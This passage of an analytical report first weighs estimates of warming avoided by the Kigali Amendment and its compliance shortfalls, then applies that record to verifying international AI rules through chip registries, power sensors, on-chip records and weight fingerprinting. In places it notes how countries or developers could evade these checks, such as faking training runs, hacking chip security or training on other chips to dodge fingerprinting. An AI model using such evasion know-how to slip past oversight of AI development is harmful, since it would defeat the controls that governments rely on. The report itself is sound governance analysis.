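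| National policies alone | 1.9–3.6 | 0.14–0.31°C | 0.10–0.27°C |
| Kigali Amendment | 0.9–1.0 | About 0.04°C | – |

All controls together therefore avoid about 0.24–0.40°C, while the amendment adds about 0.10–0.27°C to what national policies achieve.

The treaty's 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming, according to NOAA. The estimate has since fallen. The University of York's *10 Years of Kigali* (2026) says that full implementation would avoid up to 0.4°C, and reproduces a graph from the 2026 assessment that compares full compliance with a world that never had HFC controls. Lucy Carpenter, a York chemist, is one of the 2026 assessment's four leaders. The panel has published the assessment's executive summary, and the core report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA.

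### Which comparison is fair?

Comparing the treaty with national policies seems the right way to judge it, since the EU and Japan had HFC laws before the amendment. But governments had been negotiating limits since 2009, and the EU and Japan may have passed some of those laws because they expected an agreement. The United States passed its law four years after the Kigali meeting and copied the amendment's percentages, yet Velders and colleagues count it as a national policy.

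The laws of the EU, the United States and Japan reduce emissions in 2050 by only 0.4–0.5 billion tonnes, and the amendment saves another 1.0–2.6 billion. Giving the amendment all the credit for those laws would raise its total to 1.4–3.1 billion tonnes. The choice of how to assign credit therefore changes the estimate less than the choice between low and high growth.

A bigger problem is that Velders and colleagues took the "no controls" row from the 2015 projection, which they had just shown to be too high. That projection exceeds the national-policies scenario by 1.6–2.1 billion tonnes in 2050, but the laws explain only about a quarter of the difference. Most of the rest comes from lower expected HFC use in refrigeration. The estimate of 0.24–0.40°C of avoided warming therefore includes warming from emissions that might never have happened, even without the rules.

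A corrected version would start from the national-policies scenario and add back only the effect of the laws. That gives emissions of 2.3–4.1 billion tonnes in 2050 without controls. If warming rises roughly in proportion to emissions, HFCs would add about 0.17–0.35°C by 2100, and all controls together would avoid about 0.13–0.31°C.

This rough correction may be too large. If companies dropped HFC-143a because they expected rules, part of the lower use is also an effect of regulation. The projection by Velders and colleagues may also be too low for rich countries, because it leaves out the recent push for heat pumps in Europe.

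The national-policies scenario also assumes that governments would keep their laws until 2100 even without a treaty. A future parliament could repeal them, and companies would object more strongly to national limits if foreign competitors had none. The amendment makes repeal less likely, and the subtraction does not count that benefit.

### "Up to 0.5°C", "up to 1°C" and 2.5°C

Officials and campaigners often quote larger numbers, which cover different things:

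| Figure | By | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5°C | 2100 | HFC cuts, compared with high projections of use |
| Up to 1°C | 2100 | HFC cuts and more efficient cooling |
| Up to 1°C | 2050 | The Protocol's original controls on ozone-depleting gases |
| 2.5°C | 2100 | Avoided growth in CFCs, including the damage to plants |

In its October 2026 briefing, the Ozone Secretariat gave the warming avoided as "up to 0.5°C". An earlier Secretariat draft credited this figure to the 2022 study by Velders and colleagues, but they mention it only as the 2015 projection of total HFC warming. They estimate that the phase-down avoids at most 0.40°C.

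The briefing also projects that, without the amendment, emissions would have risen from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. Measured emissions were about 0.8 billion tonnes in 2019, or roughly 1.05 billion including HFC-23. Newer GWPs, which are about 10% higher, explain only part of the difference between these measurements and the briefing's 2020 figure.

The Secretariat says the amendment will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, which is hard to reconcile with that projection. If emissions rose steadily from 1.45 billion tonnes a year in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, they would total about 89 billion tonnes. Preventing 80 billion would leave only 9 billion for 31 years, or 0.3 billion a year, far less than the world was already emitting. The Secretariat's figure probably comes from a different projection. If emissions under the amendment averaged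 1 billion tonnes a year, it would prevent about 58 billion.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, its head, Megumi Seki, gave the combined figure of up to 1°C at the November 2026 meeting. It appears to be the high HFC estimate doubled. *Electricity savings and greenhouse gas emission reductions from global phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons* (Purohit, Höglund-Isaksson and colleagues, 2020) found that more efficient cooling could bring climate benefits about as large as those of the HFC cuts. Manufacturers have to redesign machines for new refrigerants anyway, and can make them more efficient at the same time. Making every technically possible improvement could save more than 20% of the world's future electricity consumption, and making only those that make economic sense would save about 15%.

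The amendment does not require any of these efficiency gains, although the Multilateral Fund now pays for some efficiency projects. The amount of CO2 they avoid also depends on how countries generate electricity, so an efficient air conditioner prevents a lot of CO2 where power comes from coal and very little where it comes from wind.

Some estimates of avoided emissions also count savings from efficient cooling or cleaner electricity. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy group, says that efficient cooling and HFC cuts could together avoid 460 billion tonnes over four decades. That is the top of the range in the United Nations and International Energy Agency report it cites, which gives 210–460 billion, depending on how fast the power supply becomes cleaner. Purohit and colleagues estimated 411–631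 billion tonnes for 2018–2100, but their total includes the effect of cleaner electricity.

The fact sheet also includes a figure of 2.5°C, from a 2021 study by Young and colleagues. They modelled a world in which CFCs had kept increasing. The extra CFCs would have caused 1.7°C of warming. Stronger ultraviolet light would also have damaged plants, which would then have absorbed less CO2, adding another 0.85°C. IGSD attributes the 1.7°C to fluorinated gases in general, but Young and colleagues attribute it to CFCs, so it does not measure the warming avoided by the Kigali Amendment.

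The estimate of up to 1°C by 2050, which IISD repeats from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, also concerns the older gases. It depends on a scenario in which emissions of ozone-depleting gases grow by 3–3.5% every year, which the treaty's 2022 assessment called extreme. According to the policy paper *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, the switch to HFCs cancelled about a tenth of the Protocol's climate benefits.

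### The effect by 2050

The Secretariat estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.1°C by mid-century. The 2022 study suggests somewhat less. With the amendment, HFCs would trap 0.09–0.10 watts per square metre in 2050 and warm the planet by about 0.05°C, or roughly half a degree per watt. Applying that ratio to the other scenarios gives these approximate savings:

| Compared with | Extra heat trapped in 2050 (watts per square metre) | Warming avoided by 2050 |
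|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.22–0.25 | 0.07–0.08°C |
| National policies alone | 0.13–0.18 | 0.02–0.04°C |

Leaks from old equipment and developing countries' late deadlines delay the benefit. Even with the amendment, HFC emissions in 2050 would be slightly higher than in 2019. Most of the avoided warming comes after 2050, because emissions would keep accumulating without the amendment.

### What the shortfalls cost

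These projections assume that every country joins and complies. By 2050 the amendment should cut emissions by 1.0–2.6 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, beyond the cuts from national policies. The table compares the known shortfalls with that reduction.

| Shortfall | Size (million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year) | Share of the amendment's saving in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained HFC-23 emissions | 148 | 6–15% |
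| The 22 countries outside the amendment | 80–210 | About 8% |
| Illegal HFC trade in the EU | 8–28 | Less than 3% |
| Reported breaches of HFC limits in 2024 | 1.5 | Less than 0.2% |

The figure for the 22 countries assumes that they never join and that their share of the savings matches their share of the world's population, about 8%. Some are poor and use little cooling, but others, such as Iran and Iraq, are hot and may use a lot.

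Smuggling may cause less warming than the table suggests. If a Chinese factory makes HFCs within its quota and a smuggler takes them to Italy, the EU exceeds its own limit, but world production stays within the treaty's limits. Smuggling adds to the world total only if the gas comes from undeclared production or from a country that is below its limit, as China is now.

Unexplained HFC-23 emissions are the largest shortfall that scientists have measured. The gap peaked in 2019, at 222 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent by NRDC's estimate, and has since shrunk. The estimates of avoided warming exclude HFC-23, so these emissions add warming beyond the 0.04°C.

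If the gap stayed at 10,000 tonnes a year from 2027 to 2100, about 630,000 tonnes of the extra gas would still be in the air in 2100, raising the concentration by 51 ppt. In 2020, HFC-23 accounted for 15% of the 0.044 watts per square metre that all HFCs trapped, according to figures from Liang and colleagues that IGSD quotes. Its concentration was then about 34 ppt. An extra 51 ppt would therefore trap about 0.01 watts per square metre and add roughly 0.005°C of warming.

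That equals 2–5% of the 0.10–0.27°C of warming that the amendment avoids beyond national policies. The share is lower than in the table because reductions in other HFCs keep growing after 2050, while this calculation holds the HFC-23 gap constant. Closing the gap would still be worthwhile because burning the gas is cheap.

If every country ran one year behind the projected path, emissions through 2050 would be 1.0–2.6 billion tonnes higher. Leaving the HFC-23 gap open from 2027 to 2050 would release about 3.6 billion tonnes, as much as delaying the whole phase-down by one and a half to three and a half years. The American changes of 2026 are a much smaller delay because they left the national limit on HFC supply in place.

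### Faster cuts and better recovery

Kaur and colleagues want governments to act faster, and IGSD calls the present timetable an "initial" schedule. The parties could speed it up through an adjustment, without new ratifications.

Velders and colleagues tested the extreme case in which the world stopped all HFC production in 2023. Existing equipment would have kept leaking, so HFCs would still have added about 0.01°C of warming in 2100, compared with 0.04°C under the amendment. A faster schedule therefore could not avoid more than about 0.03°C of additional warming by then. The reduction in 2050 would have been similar, because the heat trapped that year would have fallen to 0.03 watts per square metre. Since 2023 has passed, this maximum is now somewhat lower.

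This limit applies only if countries meet the current schedule. A faster schedule could also guard against later failures, since a five-year delay does less harm when the original deadline is earlier.

Recovering gas from old equipment looks more promising when measured in tonnes. A 2022 report by EIA, IGSD and NRDC, which the fact sheet cites, counted 61 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in HFCs and ozone-depleting gases in use or yet to be produced by 2050, and 91 billion by 2100. Recovery and leak prevention could keep a significant part of this out of the air.

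Recovering refrigerants would have a modest effect on temperature in 2100. Preventing every HFC leak from now on would avoid at most the 0.04°C of warming that these gases would otherwise add, though recovering old CFCs and HCFCs would also help. Many HFCs break down well before 2100, so recovery does most to slow warming in the coming decades. For example, less than 3% of the HFC-134a that leaks in 2050 will remain at the end of the century.

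More efficient cooling could save far more than either measure, if Purohit and colleagues are right that its benefits match those of the entire phase-down. The Green Cooling Initiative (2026) cites a UN projection that demand for cooling will more than triple by 2050 if present trends continue. The HFC limits will not rise with that demand, but electricity use will unless cooling equipment becomes more efficient or buildings need less cooling.

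## What the record suggests for monitoring AI rules added to an existing treaty

Governments that want international rules on AI could add them to an existing treaty, as they did with HFCs in Kigali. The new rules would then fall under the host treaty's secretariat, reporting system and compliance procedure. For HFCs, that meant an experienced secretariat and a fund already in operation, but also a compliance committee that can enter a country only by invitation. Much of the work on checking AI rules draws on nuclear inspection instead, so any lesson from HFCs is an inference.

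### What an AI rule might cover

Developers create an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Recent proposals would regulate different parts of this process:

- Chips: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have countries gather their AI chips at declared, monitored sites and place newly made chips under monitoring too.
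- Large training runs: *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits for any model whose development uses more than a set amount of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee them.
- Safety tests: Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule that developers must test how far a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. They could not deploy it widely until they had dealt with any unmanageable risk.
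- Incident reports: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a central body that would receive anonymous reports of worrying AI incidents, and rates this as highly feasible within a year.

### Counting chips

Countries have mostly met their HFC limits, which cover goods made in known factories and shipped through ports. AI chips are the closest counterpart because they are expensive physical goods and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A limit on chips could probably work about as well, at least for chips that their owners declare.

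The HFC limits apply to new supply and leave out HFCs already in use. A limit on the supply of new chips would likewise leave out the chips in existing data centres. Baker and colleagues expect existing chips to be a challenge, although inspectors might be able to trace many of them retroactively.

Renting creates another gap, because a treaty that counted chips by location would assign a chip in Malaysia to Malaysia even while a Chinese company was using it. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, put Nvidia servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal, although the United States restricts sales of the same chips to China. The United States did not prohibit China from renting large quantities of chips it may not buy until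 16 November 2026, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

Basing limits on past levels can also encourage countries and companies to raise those levels beforehand. Chinese producers kept HFC output high in the years that set their quotas, and a country that expected its chip limit to depend on its past holdings would have the same reason to buy chips early.

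A fixed number of chips can do more each year as hardware and software improve, whereas a tonne of HFC-134a will trap about as much heat in 2036 as it does today. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any rule could block a given AI capability forever. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on computing power would need frequent revision, and the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure would suit them well. If AI rules were added to a treaty without such a procedure, changing a limit could take years.

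### Safety tests "to the extent practicable"

The vague duty to destroy HFC-23 let companies choose how to measure their own emissions, and they reported far less than air measurements indicated. A duty to test AI models "as appropriate", with each developer choosing its own tests, could produce reports that understate risk in the same way. A developer could in good faith run a test that misses a dangerous ability, much as a plant operator can sample a vent while the incinerator happens to be running.

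A treaty could instead name the test, the pass mark and who runs it. The Multilateral Fund's agreements with Mexico and Argentina did something similar for HFC-23. But Baker and colleagues warn that a maximum test score may not capture the goal of preventing harmful capabilities. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also prepare the model to pass.

Independent testing requires access to a model that its developer wants to keep secret. Confidential Computing, a security feature that some chips already have, could solve this problem. The developer and the tester each supply encrypted data to a program that both have inspected. The chip runs the program and releases only the agreed result, without showing the tester the model's weights or the developer the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues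 think determined attackers could probably break current versions of Confidential Computing.

Incident reports would be harder to judge, because a country that reports no incidents may not have looked for any. The jump in China's reported HFC-23 emissions in 2021 probably reflected better reporting. A rise in reported AI incidents could likewise be a sign of better reporting, and a treaty that penalized countries for it would discourage honest reports.

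### How many chips do smugglers move?

Scarcity made smuggling HFCs into Europe profitable, and American export controls have made smuggling AI chips profitable too. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In one reported case, a trader resold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It combines two methods and measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

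The first begins with alleged cases in indictments and press reports, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may not have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Suppose 100,000 H100-equivalents remain after the first adjustment. Under Epoch AI's central assumption that a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the true total would be 400,000. It would be a million at a detection rate of 10% and 125,000 at 80%.

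The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 38–150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204–12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
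| Epoch AI, from alleged cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The think tank CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's seller model also follows CNAS, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

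Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled computing power makes up about a third of China's AI total, or roughly half as much as China made itself or obtained legally. As with illegal HFC trade in Europe, the estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected.

Comparing two countries' trade records can also reveal signs of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Ozone Secretariat compares countries' HFC trade reports similarly. The comparison may work for chips partly because selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so Chinese buyers have little reason to hide shipments. If China agreed to a treaty limit, its importers would also have a reason to hide them, and the mismatch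 could disappear.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Chinese government records with trade and company data to identify likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. As with HFCs, public records can reveal routes without showing how much moves along them.

### Strong evidence, but no proven breach

Strong evidence of unreported HFC-23 from eastern China has not led to a finding of breach. AI chips already provide a similar case.

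In November 2026, Will DePue of Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A new model starts as generated numbers whose pattern depends partly on the chip that produced them. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern. DePue recovered these traces from published weights and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models that four Chinese companies had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

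The match is far too strong to be chance. But it does not show where the chips were, how the companies got access or whether anyone broke the law. The companies could have rented the chips abroad, for example. The match also does not prove that the chips that generated the starting numbers were also used for training.

Even counting chips on site has not settled the Megaspeed case. The company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. After hearings in both houses of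 Congress in early December 2026, McGuire wrote that the number of diverted chips was still unknown.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. Inspectors could ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt at particular data centres. Partial penalties would come last. The parties have spent five yearly meetings on the first step, asking for clarification, over HFC-23.

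They also suggest assigning responsibility by requiring a cloud company or host government to report violations at its sites, and counting a failure to report against it. Such a rule would have required China to explain the excess HFC-23 over eastern China or accept some of the blame. It could be unfair to a government that did not know about the violations, but without a rule of this kind, each party can wait for proof that only another party holds.

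An AI amendment should probably set out these steps in advance, because a country under suspicion could block any later response that needed consensus.

### AI has no shared atmosphere to sample

A few remote stations can check the world total of HFC-23 even if every factory keeps its records secret, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays in it for more than two centuries. An AI training run uses electricity, gives off heat and produces a file, but none of these adds to a total that outsiders can measure.

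DePue's method is a partial exception, but it works only when a company publishes its weights, and a company that knew about the method could presumably evade it by generating the starting numbers on a different chip.

The nearest thing to a world total is the number of chips that factories make:

- missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips that inspectors can find

This resembles the calculation behind the HFC-23 gap, but it relies on chipmakers' own records for the number of chips made. A secret factory or a false production figure would make the result wrong. Even a correct count would not show what anyone used the chips for.

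### What the substitutes could detect

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with AI rules, so that one can catch what another misses. Three use hardware (records on the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters). The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The researchers treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites as supplements because a determined country could evade them.

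| Method | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with spot checks | Chips missing from declared sites | How owners use their chips, and chips that nobody registered |
| Power sensors | Large undeclared work at a declared site | Small jobs and hidden sites |
| Satellite images | Large new data centres | Underground, underwater or disguised sites |
| On-chip records | The code and data behind a model | Work on chips that lack the feature or that someone has hacked |
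| Inspections | Tampering, hidden rooms and missing chips | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that willing staff know about | Work by a small, loyal team |

A chip registry would record each chip's owner and location from factory to destruction, and inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. DePue's best estimates for five recent Chinese training runs range from about 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips running for two to three months, so 3,000 chips could be enough to train a major model. If a country declared a million chips and secretly moved 3,000 of them, inspectors who checked 1,000 at random would have a 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing. With 100 checks, the chance falls to 26%. The calculation assumes that the owner can't move chips around ahead of the inspectors or copy their serial numbers.

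Power sensors can show how hard chips are working. Inspectors would compare a data centre's electricity use with the amount its declared work should need. At a site with 100,000 chips, a comparison accurate to within 5% could still miss the work of 5,000 chips. Greater precision might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

Electricity figures can also reveal implausible orders without special equipment. In a smuggling case involving the American manufacturer Super Micro, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

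Satellites, some with infrared cameras, can help find large data centres. They are less useful if a developer spreads a training run across many small sites, which is becoming more practical.

On-chip records would provide the most information. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could then sign a certificate for each job stating which code and data produced which model. But individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security protections of leading chip companies, and manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after sale. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

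Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because both sides can inspect them and fit them to existing chips. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors can read if they can decrypt it. Inspectors can also rerun random parts of a training run on computers they trust and check whether the results match. But a developer might be able to fake a run that passes this test, and researchers have not solved that problem.

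Inspectors who visit a site can look for tampering and hidden rooms. The proposed 2025 agreement on superintelligence includes challenge inspections of suspected sites, but inspectors first need a lead from satellite images, an informant or an intelligence agency.

Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, so many people could know about a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum. There are encouraging signs that AI staff will speak publicly. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. But signing a letter with colleagues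 is much safer than reporting one's own government, and automation may leave fewer people who know what a company is doing.

Baker and colleagues think that methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but that a cheating country could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more optimistic. They conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

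### Detection in years, training in months

Scientists took five years to publish detailed evidence of the HFC-23 gap, and the gap was still unexplained after eleven years. If each training run takes two to three months, an AI developer could complete 20 to 30 runs in a row in five years.

Evidence on AI chips has arrived faster, but still months after the events it concerns. DeepSeek, one of the four Chinese companies, released its first Blackwell-matched models in April 2026, about seven months before DePue published his findings. By then Moonshot AI, another of the four, had released two more. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors brought charges in March 2026, alleging that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025.

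Annual reports would be even slower. Under the Montreal Protocol's deadline, something that happens in January may not be reported for almost 21 months. Parties to an AI treaty with the same deadline would often learn about a model after its developer had replaced it.

Slow detection has been tolerable for HFC-23 because each year's excess adds only a little warming. With AI, a single undeclared model could matter, and nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread. Developers would therefore need to declare large training runs before starting them, and inspectors would need data during the runs. The Montreal Protocol has no comparable advance check on HFC-23.

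### Is a chemical treaty the right guide?

One treaty is a small sample, and HFCs were a favourable case. Companies had replacement gases to sell, and American industry supported the cuts. AI developers have no similar substitute for more powerful models, and governments also want those models for military purposes. The good compliance record is therefore the least reliable part of the comparison.

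The monitoring problems are more likely to recur with AI, because they arose under easier conditions than AI rules would face. The parties had a measured world total and a short list of known factories, but they still could not explain the HFC-23 gap. AI does have one advantage, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can make HCFC-22. Evidence of chip smuggling, which falls under different laws, also supports the lesson about scarcity drawn from HFCs.

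Others would look to weapons treaties instead. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA is the better model for inspecting data centres because it uses cameras that reveal tampering and checks building designs for hidden rooms. The Montreal Protocol's committee has no comparable tools.

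But nuclear inspection has limits too. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. A trained model is also easier to copy and hide than nuclear material. Harack and colleagues see political limits on checking AI in weapons and mobile devices. Even if AI resembles nuclear technology, members of a host treaty without inspection powers would have to negotiate and ratify them. The HFC record is most useful for showing what may happen if they leave inspections out.

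The hardest objection to answer is that strict checks would drive countries away. Kigali has 176 parties, relies on self-reporting and offers developing countries funding. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) attributes the Protocol's success to binding commitments and regular reporting, backed by incentives and penalties.

For AI, which countries join may matter more than how many. Most countries have few advanced chips, but any country with large data centres could misuse them or rent them to someone who would. Funding can also come with strict checks, as it did in Mexico and Argentina. Grants of a few million dollars would not sway the largest AI companies or the governments that back them, but access to chips might. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might not need to ban sales to whole countries if exporters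 could verify how buyers use their chips.

Nobody knows whether the United States and China would accept each other's monitoring devices on those terms. Governments could have legitimate reasons to refuse. The devices might leak secrets, and if a chip shuts down when it detects a violation, a rival could trigger the shutdown as sabotage.

The HFC record suggests that weak rules are hard to tighten, so starting with self-reporting would postpone the argument over inspections but might make them hard to add later. Ten years after the Kigali Amendment was adopted, its members could not agree even on a voluntary checklist for licensing systems. By contrast, the cuts for 2047 need no new agreement, because negotiators wrote them into the text in 2016. Governments that eventually want AI inspections could likewise set the starting date in the original amendment.
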